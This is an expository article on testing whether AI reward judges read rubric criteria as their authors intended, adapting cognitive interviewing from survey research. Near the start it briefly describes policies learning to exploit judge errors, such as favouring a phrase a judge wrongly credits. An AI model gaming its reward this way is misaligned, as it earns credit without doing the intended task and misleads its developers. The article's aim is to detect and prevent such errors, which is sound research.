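# Checking Whether an AI Judge Understands a Reward Criterion as Its Author Intended

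## AI judges, written reward criteria and questionnaire pretesting

An AI judge is a language model that reads a response, usually from another language model, and returns a verdict or score based on a written criterion. Developers use judges to compare models and to train them. In training, the judge's verdicts become a reward, a number that the training procedure increases by making highly rewarded responses more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. A criterion is a single requirement, for example that a response suggests practical ways to reduce electricity use. A rubric is a set of criteria, usually weighted, for one task or prompt.

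Developers began using AI judges in training because many tasks lack an answer that a program can check. A program can compare the result of a calculation with the correct number or run tests on a piece of code, but it cannot do the same for medical advice, which may be accurate but still incomplete or hard to follow. A rubric splits the quality of such an answer into requirements that people can read and dispute, but the reward then depends on how the judge interprets them. A criterion's intended meaning is which responses its author, whether a person or a team, wants it to accept and which to reject, including in borderline cases. The judge's reading is the rule that its verdicts actually follow. If the two differ, training rewards responses that fit the judge's reading, even when the author would have rejected them.

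Survey researchers face a similar problem. A person can readily answer a question while misunderstanding what the researcher meant, and the answer alone rarely shows this. Since the 1980s, survey organisations have looked for such misunderstandings by interviewing a few people about draft questions before the survey begins. Parts of that procedure can also be used with AI judges.

### From verdicts to a reward

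Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the arithmetic that turns verdicts into a reward. Each criterion *k* in a rubric has a weight *w*, positive if the criterion describes something desirable and negative if it describes something undesirable. The judge returns a value *g* for each criterion, 1 if the criterion holds for the response and 0 if it does not. The reward is then

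$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the weights of the positive criteria the response meets and the absolute weights of the negative criteria it avoids. The denominator is the sum of all the absolute weights, so the reward lies between 0 and 1.

An invented rubric for a user who wants to use less electricity at home has three criteria: "Suggests practical ways to reduce electricity use" (weight 5), "States how much electricity each suggestion saves" (weight 3) and "Is overly verbose" (weight −4). A short response recommends LED bulbs, "which use far less power", and unplugging idle devices. It earns 5 points for practical suggestions, 0 for stating savings and 4 for avoiding verbosity, so the reward is 9/12, or 0.75. If the judge wrongly decides that the response meets the savings criterion, perhaps because "far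 less" sounds like an amount, the reward becomes 12/12, or 1.0, and a response that did state the savings could not score higher.

How much harm this does depends on the other responses to the same prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method that samples several responses to each prompt (16 in their runs) and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. If none of the 16 responses states the savings and the judge credits all of them, every reward rises by 0.25, so the differences between rewards stay the same and the criterion has no effect on training. If the judge credits only the responses that contain a phrase like "far less", training favours the phrase, and policies do learn to exploit such errors.

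The prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues give their judges includes instructions meant to prevent misreadings of the criteria. It presents all the criteria for a response in one call and requires an explanation and a true-or-false value for each. A response must satisfy every part of a criterion, except that one item is enough from a list that begins with "such as", "for example" or "including". For undesirable criteria, the judge must report whether the criterion holds, regardless of whether the response is good, so a concise answer gets "false" on "Is overly verbose". (The study's training data happened to contain only positive weights, which reduces the formula to the weighted share of criteria met.)

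### Miswritten, misread and misapplied criteria

A wrong verdict can have three causes. Suppose the author wants a figure for each saving. The author may have *miswritten* the criterion, so that it only says the response "explains the savings". The judge may have *misread* it, accepting "far less" as an amount when the text says "how much". Or the judge may have read it correctly but *misapplied* it, finding figures for four suggestions in a long response and overlooking that the fifth has none.

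Mahmoud and colleagues make a coarser distinction, between verifier failure and rubric-design limitations. Verifier failure occurs when the training judge credits a criterion but reference judges, which are stronger models kept out of training, reject it. It includes both misreading and misapplying the criterion, because comparing verdicts cannot separate the two. Rubric-design limitations occur when even strong judges applying the rubric prefer responses that look worse when judged without it. These limitations mostly concern what a whole rubric leaves out, but an author can also miswrite a single criterion.

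People often miswrite a criterion by writing too little. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviews studies in which social scientists had language models label texts, and finds that researchers most commonly did not try to define the concept they were measuring. In 13 papers covering 29 tasks, they used only a single word or short phrase, as in a prompt that asks whether a post is offensive. The labels then depend on the model's interpretation of the concept. Longer rubrics can also leave terms undefined. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) examines a detailed OpenAI rubric for political bias, whose key terms include "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". Different political traditions interpret these terms differently, and a judge has to pick one interpretation to return a score. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) discusses a related problem with conflicting criteria.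 If the rubric does not specify whether safety or concision matters more, a judge may trade one against the other and leave no record of having done so. The weights in the reward formula address this problem, but they do not define the terms within a criterion.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which compares judges' verdicts with correct labels, gives clearer cases of misreading. One rubric required that the text shown to the user be in Chinese. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed a response in English because the user had written in English, applying a general norm about matching languages instead of the written rule. In another case, the correct label was a pass, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed the response because it described the right software filter without calling it a necessary mitigation measure. These cases were selected as illustrations, so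 they are weak evidence of how often such errors occur.

A judge that misreads a criterion may be too strict rather than too lenient. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines scales whose top level uses absolute wording, such as "Entirely accurate". On one set of long answers, one judge seldom chose that level, although human raters often did. A different judge chose it for 70 of the 117 answers it rated, while it was the human label for 50 of 120. The wording is a plausible cause, but the study did not test this by rewording the scale.

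Misapplying a criterion is hard to distinguish from misreading it. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, GPT-5.4 passed a piece of code under a rubric that required similar tests to be merged into parameterised ones, although only some had been and others remained repetitive. The judge may have overlooked the repetitive tests, or it may have taken the rubric to mean that some parameterised tests suffice. A single verdict can't settle which, but many verdicts can partly separate the two explanations. A misreading should recur whenever the same feature appears, while an oversight should vary with the length of the response or between runs of the same prompt. The distinction is still not sharp, because a judge that regularly stops checking after the first item is in effect applying a looser rule.

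Sometimes the problem is unclear text rather than a faulty judge. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar examination answer that reached the correct result and gave the substance of the law but omitted the section number. Three official examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8 marks, and the grading regulation does not settle which of them was right about the omission. Three AI judges differed from all of the examiners and lowered the answer by one tier for the missing number. The AI judges' agreement with each other is not evidence that they had found the intended meaning.

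### Cognitive interviewing

The standard illustration of the problem in surveys comes from *Cognitive Interviewing*, a training guide by the survey methodologist Willis (1999). An interviewer reads a draft question to a subject who has agreed to think aloud: "How many times have you talked to a doctor in the last 12 months?" The subject counts a yearly check-up but decides that talking to a neighbour who is a doctor probably doesn't count. The subject also recalls seeing specialists about a bad knee and a chronic cough, the latter probably within the year, and talking to a doctor several times when taking the children to the paediatrician. Another visit was to a chiropractor, who may or may not be a doctor in the sense intended. The subject cannot give a number, mainly because it is unclear what the interviewer wants counted. In an ordinary survey, the same person might well have answered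 "four", and nobody would have known which visits that included.

Cognitive interviewing is the general name for this kind of pretest. A small number of people answer draft questions and explain how they understood them and reached their answers. *Cognitive interviewing*, by Cibelli Hibben and de Jong, defines the purpose as determining whether a question conveys the researcher's intended meaning. The main techniques are the think-aloud, in which the subject speaks while working out the answer, and the probe, a follow-up question about a term or about how the subject arrived at the answer. Willis also counts restatement as a kind of probe, in which the interviewer asks the subject to repeat the question in their own words.

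A forerunner of the method was used at the US Census Bureau before the 1970 census, when Donnie Rothwell ran tests in which observers encouraged people to talk aloud as they filled in forms. The method took its present shape after 22 cognitive scientists, survey researchers, statisticians and government staff met in St. Michaels, Maryland, in June 1983. The participants had answered the National Health Interview Survey beforehand, according to *The Seminar*, the Committee on National Statistics' record of the meeting. The survey's sponsor, the National Center for Health Statistics, had a practical interest because sampling and data processing had improved a good deal, but questionnaire design "remains essentially an art", as *Laboratory based Research on the Cognitive Aspects of Survey Methodology* put it in 1985.

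That year the Center opened the first cognitive laboratory in the federal government. *Interagency Collaboration among the Cognitive Laboratories* (Martin, Schechter and Tucker, 1999) dates the Bureau of Labor Statistics' laboratory work from 1987 and the Census Bureau's laboratory from 1988. The Center's first project, a set of questions on cancer risk, revealed conceptual problems that the usual field tests would have missed. By 1995 the Census Bureau required every new or revised question in its demographic surveys to be pretested with cognitive interviews or another rigorous method.

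Martin and colleagues also report a case that shows how much small differences in wording can matter. Two federal surveys estimated how many people in the United States could not see well enough to read newsprint. One counted people who had difficulty reading it and arrived at 9.7 million, while the other counted people who could not read it and arrived at 4.2 million. Interviews with 30 subjects suggested two further reasons for the gap. Only one survey made clear that the question referred to sight with glasses, and the other asked earlier questions about vision, which may have influenced the answers. A sample of 30 is too small to establish how much each difference contributed.

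In *Cognitive Interviews*, Alcser and Conrad (2007) report that these interviews most often find problems with the meanings of individual words and with the logic of wording that contains several "ands" and "ors". This bears directly on reward criteria, because rubrics consist largely of both. In *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?*, Hinck, King and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to automate the follow-up conversation and found large gaps between intention and understanding even in some of the most common survey questions. They add that researchers rarely use these interviews because they take so much time.

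### The four stages of an answer

The interviews are based on a simple model of how people answer questions, which the psychologist Roger Tourangeau set out in a paper for the St. Michaels participants, printed in the *Background Papers* by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues. A respondent has to understand the question (comprehension), recall the relevant facts (retrieval), make a judgment if the question needs one (Willis calls this stage decision) and choose an answer to report (response). Each stage has its own errors. If the question is about doctor's visits in the past two weeks, one person might take this to mean the current calendar week and the one before. Another might remember two similar visits as one, a third might misdate a visit, and a fourth might leave one out from embarrassment. The order of the stages also varies, and some respondents choose their answer before the interviewer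 has finished the question.

A judge's task divides in a similar way, although nothing shows that a language model works through the stages as separate steps.

**Comprehension** is what the judge takes the criterion to require. Tourangeau stresses that readers add a great deal that the text does not contain. When Thoreau borrows an axe, we assume he means to cut wood, but if Raskolnikov borrowed one, we would assume he meant to kill someone. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points out that a language model labelling texts may likewise draw on its prior associations with a label's name, or it may follow the definition or the labelled examples in the prompt. When all three lead to the same answer, accuracy does not reveal which one the model used, so the study reassigns the definitions to different labels to make the sources conflict. A judge may similarly score "conciseness"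 by the word's usual meaning and ignore the author's definition.

Neighbouring questions also affect how people understand a question. People asked how happy they are in general may answer differently after a question about their marriage, possibly because they assume the general question is about the rest of their life. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) finds a similar effect in AI judges, whose verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria in the prompt even when the response stays the same. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested grading each criterion separately on medical responses, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. The two findings are compatible, because individual verdicts can shift in both directions and leave average agreement nearly unchanged.

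**Retrieval** differs most between survey respondents and AI judges. A respondent searches memory, while a judge must find the relevant passages in the response in front of it. For a criterion about factual accuracy, the judge also needs facts learned in training. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* describes a case in which the judge passed a table row that contained the market, the study period and the main conclusion, but overlooked other required fields. The judge failed to search properly, whether or not it understood the criterion.

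**Decision** covers borderline cases, such as whether "about a tenth of your bill" counts as stating how much electricity a measure saves. Willis also places motivation and the wish to look good at this stage. A judge has biases of its own, although it does not get bored as a respondent does. *Mitigating Rubric Interference* reviews literature on judges' preferences for longer responses, responses in a certain position and their own output.

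**Response** means fitting the result into the permitted format, which is easy to get wrong when a criterion is negative. Suppose a judge correctly finds the short answer about electricity concise and returns "true" on "Is overly verbose", meaning that the answer passes. The judge has understood the criterion and assessed the answer correctly, but the reward still falls from 9/12 to 5/12, or about 0.42.

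### Where a judge differs from a respondent

The most useful difference between an AI judge and a human respondent is that the judge can be questioned again with no memory of earlier runs. A person who has already explained a question can't come to it fresh, so an interviewer who wants to try another wording needs another person. Alcser and Conrad recommend 25 to 30 interviews per round, mainly because of cost, although in one study new problems kept appearing up to 50 interviews. A tester can run a judge thousands of times and change a single word between runs. The tester also doesn't need to sample a population, because the judge being tested is the one that will assign the rewards. But all those runs question only one respondent, and an updated version of the model is a different respondent.

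Statistics designed for testing people can mislead when applied to AI judges. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) discusses reliability coefficients such as KR-20, which describes how consistently a set of pass-or-fail items measures the same thing. When the coefficient is computed from a judge's verdicts, it depends partly on which responses the tester included, so a high value is not a property of the judge alone. To learn about the judge itself, a tester needs either correct verdicts for comparison or several phrasings of the instruction. A criterion's author can supply correct verdicts by writing responses and deciding in advance whether each should pass. Survey researchers seldom have this advantage, since they rarely know, for example, how often a respondent actually saw a doctor.

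An AI judge's explanation of its verdict is weak evidence of how it understood a criterion. Language models learn to produce plausible text, so a judge asked why it passed a response will give a fluent reason whether or not that reason had anything to do with the verdict. In *After the Seminar*, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus warned that people asked afterwards how they reached an answer also often give the strategy they think they should have used. Willis makes the same point about late probes, which may lead subjects to fabricate an explanation. Survey researchers responded by collecting people's thoughts while they answer, when those thoughts are still fresh. Whether timing helps with an AI judge is much less clear, because its explanation is more generated text whenever it is given. A judge's account of a criterion can suggest where to look for a misreading, but its verdicts have to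 be checked to confirm one.

Cibelli Hibben and de Jong note that subjects in a laboratory tend to think harder than respondents in the field, so pretest interviews can underestimate the errors in the real survey. Similarly, an AI judge that explains one criterion at length during a test may behave differently when it grades a whole rubric in a single call.

### What researchers have tried so far

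No published study appears to have put a reward judge through a complete cognitive interview, with thinking aloud, restatement and probes, and then compared the findings with the judge's verdicts. The closest precedent is *Codebook LLMs* (2024), which studies models that label political texts using a codebook, a document that defines each category. It proposes four tests that can be run without knowing the correct labels. They examine whether the model can recall parts of the codebook, whether it follows the instructions, and whether its labels stay the same when the categories are reordered. Passing these tests is less informative than failing them, because a model could repeat a definition from its prompt without applying it, and a model that ignored the definitions could still pass the reordering test.

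Each technique therefore needs its own evidence, and some of that evidence is discouraging. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 medical conversations but kept the responses the same. The verdict reversed as expected in only 16.8% of pairs in the Gemma condition and 32.2% in the LLaMA condition. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some responses may fail both a criterion and its opposite, so the ideal rate could be somewhat below 100%. Even so, a judge that followed the text closely should have reversed its verdict far more often.

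Clearer wording does not necessarily help either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editing procedure that used no human labels clarified rubrics on which a panel of judges disagreed. The judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people. Models can also be unreliable at finding flaws in questions. In *LLMs for survey pretesting*, which used questions meant for human respondents, the open-weight models detected more of the flawed questions than the proprietary model did, but were much worse at telling flawed questions from sound ones.

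## Writing down what the criterion is meant to reward

A verdict is a misreading only if it departs from what the author intended, and authors rarely write that down in full. Their intention tends to emerge bit by bit, when someone disputes a verdict. By then it is hard to separate what the author meant all along from what the author has just decided. Checking a judge therefore starts with the author writing a separate, more detailed record of what the criterion is meant to reward. The tester marks the judge's verdicts right or wrong against this record, while the judge sees only the criterion.

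Suppose a rubric for answers to health questions contains this criterion: "The response tells the user when to seek urgent care and explains why." Its author uses "urgent care" to mean same-day, in-person care. The author also intends the response to state at least one specific warning sign outright and explain what that sign could indicate.

A reader could not work all of this out from the criterion's wording. In the United States, "urgent care" can also mean a type of walk-in clinic. A response could answer "when" with "if you feel worse", which doesn't name a sign to watch for, and "why" with "to be on the safe side", which would justify almost any advice. A judge could reasonably read the criterion as accepting these phrases, and would then reward the wrong responses.

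### What the record contains

*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual components of a criterion as a name, a definition, a scale and examples. The record needs definitions and examples too, but it should give more space to what the criterion excludes and to cases near the boundary.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. An ambiguous term has several meanings, such as "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term, such as "tall", has one meaning with an uncertain boundary. A definition can resolve ambiguity by settling which meaning of "urgent care" the criterion's author has in mind. It is less useful for a vague term like "specific", because any definition would need more vague words, so the author does better to give verdicts on borderline examples.

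The table shows invented entries for a user who asks how to look after a hand cut that has become red and sore.

| Wording in the response | Author's verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "If red streaks run up your arm, see a doctor in person that day, because the infection may be spreading." | Pass | All three elements are present |
| "Go to the emergency department if red streaks appear, as the infection may be spreading." | Pass | An emergency department implies same-day care in person |
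| "If it gets worse, go to a clinic that day, as the infection may be spreading." | Fail | "Gets worse" is not a specific sign |
| "If red streaks appear, ring a nurse helpline today, as the infection may be spreading." | Fail | The care is not in person |
| "If red streaks appear, go to a clinic that day, to be on the safe side." | Fail | No account of what the streaks could indicate |
| "Watch the colour of your skin, and go to a clinic that day if the infection seems to be spreading." | Fail | The response only hints at the sign |

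Each failing response lacks only one of the three elements, so a wrong verdict on it suggests which part of the intended meaning the judge misunderstood. The record should also list features that are irrelevant to the verdict, such as the response's tone or its advice on cleaning the cut.

The author also has to decide how to handle conflicts. A response might give a proper warning and then tell the user that red streaks can wait until Monday. The author fails this response because the user can no longer tell when to seek care. Another criterion in the same rubric might reward brevity, so the author records that a missing warning matters more than a few extra sentences. The record should also cover prompts the criterion does not apply to. A question about dandruff may give no reason to mention same-day care, so the author leaves the criterion out of the rubric for such prompts.

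The author should write all this before seeing any of the judge's verdicts. Ashktorab and colleagues had 15 practitioners refine criteria while reviewing an AI evaluator's results, and found that they changed their own judgments as well as the criteria. Some of these changes may have corrected real mistakes. But if an author sees the judge's verdict first and then agrees with it, nobody can tell whether the judge understood the criterion or the author deferred to the judge. Reading the responses without the verdicts carries much less risk and usually helps.

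### Rubrics that do not determine a winner

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* shows that judges comparing two responses often return a definite verdict even when the rubric does not support one. In its introductory example, a user asks how to get to campus. Response A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Response B selects one option and stays within 12 words. The rubric has four criteria, and each response passes the two that the other fails. If A's two criteria are weighted 0.35 each and B's 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and if the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin.

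The paper counts a winner as supported only if it wins under every weighting that the rubric allows. Let *x* hold the difference between the responses on each criterion, with +1 where only A passes, −1 where only B passes and 0 where they are equal. If *W* is the set of allowed weightings, A is a supported winner only when

$$\min_{w \in W} \; w^{\top}x > 0$$

The rubric supports B only when the maximum value is below zero. In the campus example, the value ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, so the rubric supports neither response.

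The researchers used this idea to build TradeoffBench, a benchmark of 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. A program can check each answer for correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In 1,345 of the pairs, each answer beats the other on at least one criterion. To rule out mistakes in reading the answers, the researchers gave six open-weight judges only a list of which answer was better on each criterion. They instructed the judges to pick an answer only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and explicitly banned weights, priorities and majority voting.

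With reasoning switched off, all six judges were right on every pair without a conflict. On the 1,345 conflicts, they should have declined to choose, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the judge. Some of these choices depended on which answer came first. Across five of the judges, 577 choices stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order. All 577 went to the answer that was better on more criteria, following the majority rule that the prompt had banned.

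Judges that reason before answering almost never made this error on such lists, with 2 violations in 9,720 judgments. Reasoning helped less when the rubric had no rule for conflicts. When GPT-6.1-sol read the answers themselves, it named a winner in 176 of 400 presentations of conflicting pairs, and in 119 of those (29.8% of the 400) it did not state the trade-off its choice depended on. When the prompt included the rule, it did not name a winner in any of the 400. The required output format also changed, so the rule may not account for the whole difference, but a drop from 176 to zero is strong evidence that stating the rule helps.

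These tests compare two responses across several criteria, whereas the urgent-care judge applies one criterion to one response. If that judge also went by the majority, it would pass the four failing responses in the table, since each contains two of the three required elements. TradeoffBench does not test for this error, but the author's cases would reveal it.

The study also shows why the author, not someone else, should supply the verdicts in the record. In MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, four people compare each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each also gives an overall preference. The researchers used the same fixed rule to predict a person's overall preference from the three component ratings. With that person's own ratings, the rule was wrong in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%). With the average of the other three people's ratings, it was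 wrong in 780 (28.8%). Using a single other person's ratings gave a similar gap, so averaging did not cause it.

Part of the 0.6% may come from people wanting to be consistent, since the same person gave both the component ratings and the overall preference. Even so, a colleague who follows the author's rule perfectly can reach different verdicts from the author by applying "helpful" differently.

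Writing down a trade-off settles more comparisons, but the additional decisions are less reliable. On HUMAINE, another set of human comparisons, the researchers declared that each of four criteria had a weight between 0.20 and 0.40. This settled a further 2.5% of comparisons. These decisions disagreed with people's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for comparisons that needed no trade-off. An author who adds a priority rule should therefore judge a few cases that depend on it.

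### An official rubric with two readings

The problem persists even with careful drafting, as *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* found with the grading regulation for the Thai bar examination. The regulation sorts answers by whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion earns at most 1 mark out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable, and 7 or 8 if the reasoning is good. The answer described earlier, which received marks of 1, 7 and 8, could fall into either category because it omitted the decisive section number.

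All three examiners graded 15 answers, and three of those answers, including this one, had this omission. On each of the three, the same examiner gave at most 2 marks while the other two gave at least 6. The examiners largely agreed on the remaining 12 answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Including the three disputed answers lowered alpha to 0.36.

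By contrast, 22 of the 26 AI judges gave the disputed answers an average of at least 5 marks, close to the two lenient examiners. Three judges fell between the lenient and strict examiners. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near the strict examiner, with an average of 2.33, though it gave one of the three answers 5.5. The pattern held across vendors, prices and model sizes, but it rests on three answers to a single question, so the exact split could easily change with more data.

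If the criterion's author shares the strict examiner's view, nearly all of these judges would be wrong in the same direction, and choosing the judge that agrees best with a panel of experts would favour the majority's reading. The regulation left open how to treat missing citations, and one sentence about them would have settled it. The urgent-care record settles a similar question by requiring the response to state the sign outright, which determines how to grade a response that conveys the danger without naming the sign.

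### Conventions known only to the raters

Human raters may share an understanding that is missing from the written criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* suggests this as one reason judges often give lower scores than people do. In one of its datasets, trained raters scored essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12 on a five-level scale. The grammar levels differ mainly in words of quantity, from errors "throughout" to "many", "some" and "minimal". Four judges chose the raters' exact level on only 0.4% to 19.0% of essays, whereas one rater matched the other on about 50%. The raters had presumably learned how many errors are normal for such students, but the judges had only the descriptions.

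The levels for cohesion mention things a reader can point to, such as transitional words. The same judges matched the raters' cohesion level on 36% to 45% of essays, and the raters matched each other on 45%.

In another comparison, raters used the same criterion to score how engaging chatbot replies were in two collections of conversations. On average, the four judges scored 0.7 to 1.0 levels below the raters in one collection and at most 0.3 below in the other. The researchers suggest that raters judged each reply against the others in its collection, a standard the criterion does not include.

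In a third case, the raters had to decide whether a reply made good use of a supplied fact, but the criterion did not apply to 18 replies because no fact had been supplied. The raters passed all 18, while each of the three language-model judges failed 12 or 13 of them. Either verdict could be a reasonable reading of the criterion's text, and only its author can choose between them.

This account is tentative because the researchers inferred the conventions from the judges' errors and did not test whether adding a convention to the criterion would improve the scores. Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no explanation, also fits the account poorly. It differed from the raters in the same direction as the other judges on only four of the seven criteria the researchers examined. Across all the essay traits, one version of Decider matched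 the raters' level 51.0% of the time, and the raters matched each other's 51.4% of the time. That version had the same descriptions as the other judges, so missing conventions cannot be the whole explanation.

A doctor who writes a criterion may take "warning sign" to mean a recognised symptom of a dangerous condition, and may not think this worth writing down. To find such assumptions, an author can ask someone outside the field to use the written record to judge a few responses, and to explain any verdict that differs from the author's.

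### Who settles an ambiguous term

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* discusses more generally what happens when nobody settles a term's meaning in advance. The term has several legitimate interpretations, and a model selects one without the discussion through which people would normally decide what it means. The paper calls this "ambiguity collapse". People and institutions also choose between interpretations, but the paper argues that models differ in three ways. A model applies its choice to a very large number of cases. Users tend to treat its output as the answer, whereas they might treat a person's opinion as one view to consider. And a model's choice generally lacks the named authors, stated reasons and way to appeal that decisions by courts or medical bodies usually have.

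All three apply to a reward judge. It may give thousands of verdicts in a training run, and the training procedure uses each one without checking it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* also describes how a forced label hides borderline cases. If the judge returns 1 for a doubtful response, that response gets the same reward as a clear pass.

The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not measure how often this causes harm. It acknowledges that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful, as a judge does whenever it returns a score, so the realistic aim is for the criterion's author to choose the meaning and record it.

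When a team writes the criterion, open wording sometimes lets people with different goals agree on a text, and a precise definition can break that agreement. Two colleagues may both approve of the urgent-care criterion even though one wants to prevent missed emergencies and the other wants to prevent needless hospital visits. If they decide the borderline cases separately and then compare their verdicts, they will find the disagreement before the judge's verdicts settle it for them.

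### Criteria that change during grading

The main objection to writing the record first is that people may not know what they want until they have graded some responses. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this *criteria drift*. They asked nine practitioners to use EvalGen, a tool that proposes criteria, collects a user's grades and selects automatic checks that agree with those grades. Participants thought aloud for up to 40 minutes while checking a language model's extraction of well-known names from 100 tweets.

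Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any output that contained anything other than proper nouns. After seeing how often that happened, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another had forbidden hashtags, then saw outputs that turned "#Nike" into "Nike". The participant had not considered whether that was acceptable, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". Shankar and colleagues describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to grade outputs to work out their criteria.

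Later work supports the observation. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents the scoring tool Attune, criticises earlier tools for requiring criteria at the outset. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, argue that some defects appear only when a rubric is applied to several different attempts at a task. In their invented example, a user asks for a new column in one sheet of a workbook and no changes to the others. The criterion "no other sheet is modified" seems clear until one attempt restyles a header on another sheet without changing any data.

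So the author should read a varied set of responses before writing the record. One EvalGen participant recommended looking at 20 or more examples first. This will not catch everything, and Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because new outputs keep raising new questions. Their study was too short to show whether changes to the criteria would have slowed.

Not every change is an improvement. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to suit the model. Hasanbeig and colleagues report both outcomes from an automated procedure that compares attempts by three different models and then repairs the rubric. AI reviewers examined 19 repairs that a single attempt had not prompted, and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. The harmful repairs included accepting a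 mistake that all three models had made. This is a serious risk for a criterion used in training, because the standard could move towards whatever the policy already does.

People also change their verdicts while still valuing the same qualities. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two overall ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. A person's score on the 0–10 scale would have to move by about 4.4 points before we could be confident of a real change. Yet participants gave qualities such as originality and clarity much the same relative importance both times. Early research ideas are unusually hard to rate, and a pass-or-fail decision about a warning sign should be steadier. Still, a single reversed verdict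 is poor evidence that the author's intention has changed.

The objection is therefore a reason to revise the record openly and date each change. An entry should give the old rule, the new rule, the response that prompted the change and the author's reason. In the invented example, the record of 3 March requires in-person care. On 10 March the author reads a response that tells a user in a remote area to call an ambulance if red streaks appear. The author adds to the record that an ambulance counts, because paramedics will examine the user in person, and then checks whether any earlier verdict must change. Shankar and colleagues likewise suggest that, after updating a criterion, users reassess outputs they have already graded, as teachers do when they adjust a marking scheme partway through.

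Dates also keep the comparison with the judge fair. The tester can mark each verdict against the version of the record in force when the test began, and can set aside any case that led to a revision. If the judge's own verdict prompted the revision, the author should note that in the entry. Otherwise an author could gradually redefine the criterion until the judge appeared to have understood it. A change to the record may also require rewording the criterion, but that is a separate decision and should be dated separately.

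Some cases will remain undecided. The author may be unable to say, for example, whether "because it could be something serious" explains what red streaks could indicate. The record should mark such cases as undecided, and the tester should count neither verdict on them as an error. Zhang and colleagues used repeated ratings to measure how consistent people were. An author can do the same on a small scale by judging the borderline cases again a few weeks later, without looking at the first verdicts. If a verdict changes and the author can't say why, that case should also be marked as undecided.

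## Having the judge think aloud while it scores

A tester can use the author's record to mark verdicts right or wrong, but a wrong verdict doesn't show which words of the criterion the judge interpreted differently from the author. Having the judge think aloud can suggest which words to check. The think-aloud is the text the judge produces along with its verdict, either because the prompt asks for an explanation or because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The tester reads this transcript for signs that the judge applied a different rule from the author's.

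### Collecting the transcripts

The tester starts with clear and borderline responses that the author has already judged. A wrong verdict on a clear case suggests that the judge reads the criterion very differently from the author, while borderline cases reveal smaller differences. For the urgent-care criterion, an invented test set contains 60 responses to health questions, of which 20 clearly pass, 20 clearly fail and 20 are borderline. The policy wrote some of these responses, because the judge will be scoring the policy's text in training.

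The judge should run exactly as it will in training, with the same model version, the whole rubric in the same order, the same output format, and the same settings for randomness and amount of reasoning. If the training prompt already asks for an explanation of each verdict, as the prompt of Mahmoud and colleagues does, the tester only has to save those explanations.

A language model writes from beginning to end, so its reasoning can influence the verdict only if it is written first. The tester should note whether the reasoning in each transcript comes before or after the verdict.

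If the training prompt asks for a bare verdict, the tester has to add a request for reasoning. In *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews*, Conrad and Blair describe training interviewers to ask respondents to report everything that passed through their heads while answering, without planning what to say. A similar request to a judge would be "Write down what you consider as you decide, then give your verdict". "Justify your verdict" is worse because it asks for a defence.

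### Coding a transcript

Here is an invented transcript. The user has a red, sore cut on one hand, and the response recommends cleaning it and ends with "see a doctor if it gets worse". The judge writes:

> The criterion asks whether the user learns when to get care and why. "See a doctor if it gets worse" covers when. A cut that gets worse is probably infected, and an infection can spread, so the reason is clear. The advice is also calm and won't alarm anyone. The criterion is met.

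The tester codes four things in each transcript and compares them with the author's record.

| What to code | In this transcript | In the author's record |
|---|---|---|
| Terms the judge defined | "When" includes "if it gets worse" | The response must name a specific warning sign |
| Evidence it cited | The advice to see a doctor, and an infection that can spread | The advice is in the response, but the infection is not |
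| Requirements it skipped | Same-day care in person | The response must make both clear |
| Requirements it added | A calm tone | Tone is irrelevant |

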